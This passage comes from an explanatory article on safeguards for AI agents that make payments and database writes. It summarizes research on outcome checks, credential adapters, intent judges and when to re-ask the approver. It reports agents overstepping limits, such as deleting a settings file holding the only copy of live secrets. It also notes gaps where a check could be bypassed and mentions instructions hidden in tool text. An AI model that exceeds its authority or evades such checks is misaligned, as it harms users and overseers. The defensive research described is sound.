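6. It saves the decision. Later work, such as reconciling the accounts, can start only if the saved record confirms an exact result. Otherwise that work halts.

The PostgreSQL version of EffectMatch locks the relevant tables while it makes the comparison. Nadia has already approved by then, so other people don't have to wait while she reads. The researchers measured a median of about 13 milliseconds for a small database operation, or 29 with the check in step 3.

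Step 1 detects the blocklisting only if the task's state includes the vendor's status. If another department keeps the blocklist in a separate system, the state that EffectMatch reads may not change, and the approval will still appear current.

The list of permitted changes also has to come from someone other than the agent. If the agent wrote the list from its own command, a mistake in the command would carry over to the list, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

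### Tests with 206 tasks

The researchers tested EffectMatch on 206 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task three times normally, three times with a write left out, and three times with a write repeated. They compared EffectMatch with no check and with a simpler system that discards the result if a tool reports an error:

| Outcome, out of 618 runs in each row | No check | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
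|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result saved in normal runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong result saved after an omitted write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In many runs, the fault did not change the final result. For example, setting an invoice to "paid" twice leaves it paid. EffectMatch could still save these results because it compares the outcome, not the number of calls. In normal runs, the simpler system discarded 21 correct results because the agent had recovered from an error.

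The approved result for each of the 206 tasks came from an earlier run without faults. The test therefore shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the correct answer, but not that a company can write that answer in advance. A smaller test on 12 tasks comes closer to showing this, because the researchers worked out the approved results from the request, the starting data and the business rules before running anything.

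They introduced four kinds of fault: omitted writes, repeated writes, altered values and extra changes. Of the 48 combinations of task and fault, 39 produced a wrong result. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs and accepted the results of the other nine, in which the repeated write was harmless.

The researchers chose the faults, so the figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes. In a separate test with live agents, all 108 runs on six tasks produced the correct result, so EffectMatch had no real mistakes to catch. It failed to save 3 of the 54 correct results it handled, until the researchers changed how the software finished a task.

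### A payment request with no reply

EffectMatch can hold a database transaction open, but it can't do this with an ordinary bank transfer. When an outside service can't roll back a change, EffectMatch can restrict the request before sending it and read the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or unknown, it stops later work and doesn't resend the request automatically. Reversing a transfer is a new action that needs its own approval.

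In a test on GitHub, researchers changed an issue's title separately from the approved request. EffectMatch detected all 40 mismatches and blocked the next step each time, but the wrong titles stayed in place. It also blocked the next step in all 40 runs where it couldn't read the result.

AID-Guard deals more fully with a missing reply, where either a retry or a new approval from Nadia could lead to a second payment.

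Before sending the request, AID-Guard checks that the request is exactly the one Nadia approved and that the payment service's current state still meets the approved conditions. If no reply arrives, AID-Guard keeps the approval marked as used and looks up the original request at the payment service. It allows one replacement request, and only if the service confirms that the payment didn't happen and guarantees to reject the original if it arrives late, much as a storage server uses a fencing token to reject late writes. If the service can't give that guarantee, the payment stays unresolved until someone finds out what happened.

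Tong and colleagues tested this with Stripe, a payment company, in a mode that moves no real money. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In another 30, a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't show what happens when the confirmation does.

The protection lasts only as long as the outside service keeps a record of the original request. Resend, an email service that the researchers also tested, keeps request keys for 24 hours. AID-Guard's prototype also raised the median time for a normal request from 2.9 seconds to 6.8 seconds, with most of the extra time spent on repeated permission checks and saving records.

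### Keeping the credential from the agent

None of these checks works if the agent can bypass them. The preprint *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a particular problem with agents. When a person approves and merges a code change herself, her login authorizes the merge. With an agent, the agent may hold the login that authorizes the merge while a person reviews the change elsewhere. Similarly, if Nadia's agent holds the company's bank credential, it can pay the invoice even if she refuses.

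In their design, only a small program called the adapter holds the credential. Nadia's decision goes into a ledger that programs can add to but not edit, together with the evidence she saw. The adapter makes the payment only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took included the approval required for that route. A shortcut for urgent payments can't skip Nadia if the company requires her approval there too.
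2. The decision used the same version of the company's policy, and the same record of earlier decisions, that the workflow fixed at its start.
3. The hash of the payment matches the approved one. If Nadia corrected the amount, it must match her corrected version.
4. If the system reuses an earlier decision, the circumstances match, the earlier approver's authority is still sufficient, and the ledger has a new record for this use. If an automatic rule made the decision, the rule's own checks must pass.

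These conditions catch a missing approval or a changed payment, but they don't require the adapter to recheck the vendor's status. If the company blocklists the vendor during the workflow, the adapter could still accept Nadia's approval. The adapter also wouldn't detect a notification written by a trigger, because it checks the request before sending it.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands where they can access the user's own credentials. To keep an agent from using such credentials, a company could give the adapter short-lived credentials, block the agent's network access to the bank, or run the agent's tools in an environment that contains no credentials. A faulty agent could then still prevent a payment, but it couldn't make one without the adapter.

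The researchers replayed 271,035 records of past work: 33,056 pull requests from agents, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited, and 1,447 writing suggestions. Where a record included the reviewed item, the replay always reproduced its hash. Such records therefore contain enough information to rebuild part of the ledger. None of the records contained proof of the reviewer's authority, and the researchers didn't compare their design with a working approval system. The replay therefore shows that the design is feasible, but not that it prevents mistakes or saves time in practice.

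The replay also tested how often software could skip a review. One rule skipped short translations that appeared low-risk and passed automatic checks. For about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped, the result differed from the human reviewer's decision, though some of those differences may have been small changes of style.

### A goal with limits

Suppose Nadia tells the agent to settle invoice 4711 unless the company has stopped dealing with the vendor. Approving a goal like this can work better than approving an exact call when circumstances change. If the vendor replaces the invoice with two smaller ones, the agent can pay both without another approval. If the agent learns that the company has blocklisted the vendor, it can stop even though the call and the permitted change are still the same. The conditions in an open payment mandate give a shopping agent similar freedom, but software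 can check a price limit more easily than it can interpret a goal.

The main risk is that the agent fills in whatever the request leaves out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a preprint, studies harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent removes only the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four products shown deleted an old settings file that held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system.

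*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports a study covering 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent was responding to that sentence instead of working out the limits from the task. This result gives someone in Nadia's position a good reason to state limits explicitly, although she can only state the ones she thinks of.

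The preprint *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests system-administration requests that are unclear in three ways. For invoices, the equivalents would be:

- "Deal with invoice 4711", which doesn't specify the action.
- "Mark the printer invoice as paid", when there are two printer invoices.
- "Clear the old invoices", which could cover three records or three thousand.

In the study, agents consistently overstepped the limits of such requests, across different products and models. A test that checks only whether the agent completed the task can miss this. For example, if the agent marks both printer invoices as paid when Nadia meant only one, it would pass the test because the one she meant is paid.

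*Intent Contracts* (2026), a preprint, describes software that tries to enforce a user's intent. A separate model receives the user's messages, the requested action and a record of earlier calls, and is instructed to carry out only what the user's messages support. It doesn't receive the text that tools return, so a sentence hidden in a vendor's document can't authorize a payment. But it may not receive the blocklist either, so trusted software would have to supply the vendor's status separately.

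### Who judges the result?

The agent is bad at checking its own work. If it wrongly assumed that Nadia meant both printer invoices, it will probably assume the same thing when it checks the result.

A second model can judge the action from the user's point of view. The preprint *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes instructions for such a judge to compare the agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think she had authorized, given the request and any stated limits. The judge also considers whether the user would be surprised or annoyed after seeing all the changes and effects.

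That is a useful standard for the notification. If the company always tells vendors when it pays them, Nadia probably wouldn't mind the message. She might mind if the trigger sent it to every vendor on file. But the judges in that preprint see only what the agent saw. If the database reports "success" and doesn't mention the trigger, the judge has no record of the notification to assess. A better arrangement would give the judge the database's own record of changes, like the one EffectMatch collects.

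Nadia knows best what she meant, but she can't authorize everything. If company policy forbids payments to blocklisted vendors, a payment to one is wrong even if she still wants to make it. The system therefore has to check the limits on her authority separately from her intent, and those limits can change after she approves.

### When to ask again

A second question is worth asking if

p × L > c,

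where p is the chance that Nadia would now refuse, L is the loss if the agent goes ahead against her wishes, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose asking costs 5 dollars and a wrong payment would lose 8,000. The agent should ask if there is more than a 1 in 1,600 chance that she would refuse. If an unwanted notification would cost only 10 dollars, it should ask only if the chance is above one half.

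In most real cases, these figures are rough guesses. The formula also assumes that Nadia reads each question carefully, which is less likely if the system asks her about every harmless notification. If the same notification appears with every payment, the company can add that specific message to the permitted changes so that the system stops asking about it.

If the payment service hasn't replied, asking Nadia doesn't help, because she doesn't know whether the payment went through either. The system should first look up the request at the service and ask her only if it needs a decision about what to do next.

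A limit set before the work starts can also turn out to be wrong. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a preprint, a coding agent receives a description of each file's role before it starts, including which files it should only inspect or leave alone. The design doesn't settle whether the agent should obey, challenge or revise that description if the task appears to require a file it was told to leave alone.

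Suppose Nadia has told her agent not to edit vendor records, but it can't pay invoice 4711 because the vendor's bank details are missing. The agent should explain the problem and ask for permission to make that one edit. If it could revise the limit itself, the limit would give her little protection, and if it simply stopped, the invoice would stay unpaid and she might not find out why. In *Intent Contracts*, repeated refusals make the software stop further work until the user responds, so the agent can't keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

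The new question should show what has changed since the first approval. For the blocklisting, it could read, "You approved this payment at 1:30. The company blocklisted the vendor at 2:10." If Nadia is allowed to make an exception and does so, the system should treat her answer as a new single-use approval tied to the vendor's current status and check that status again just before paying.
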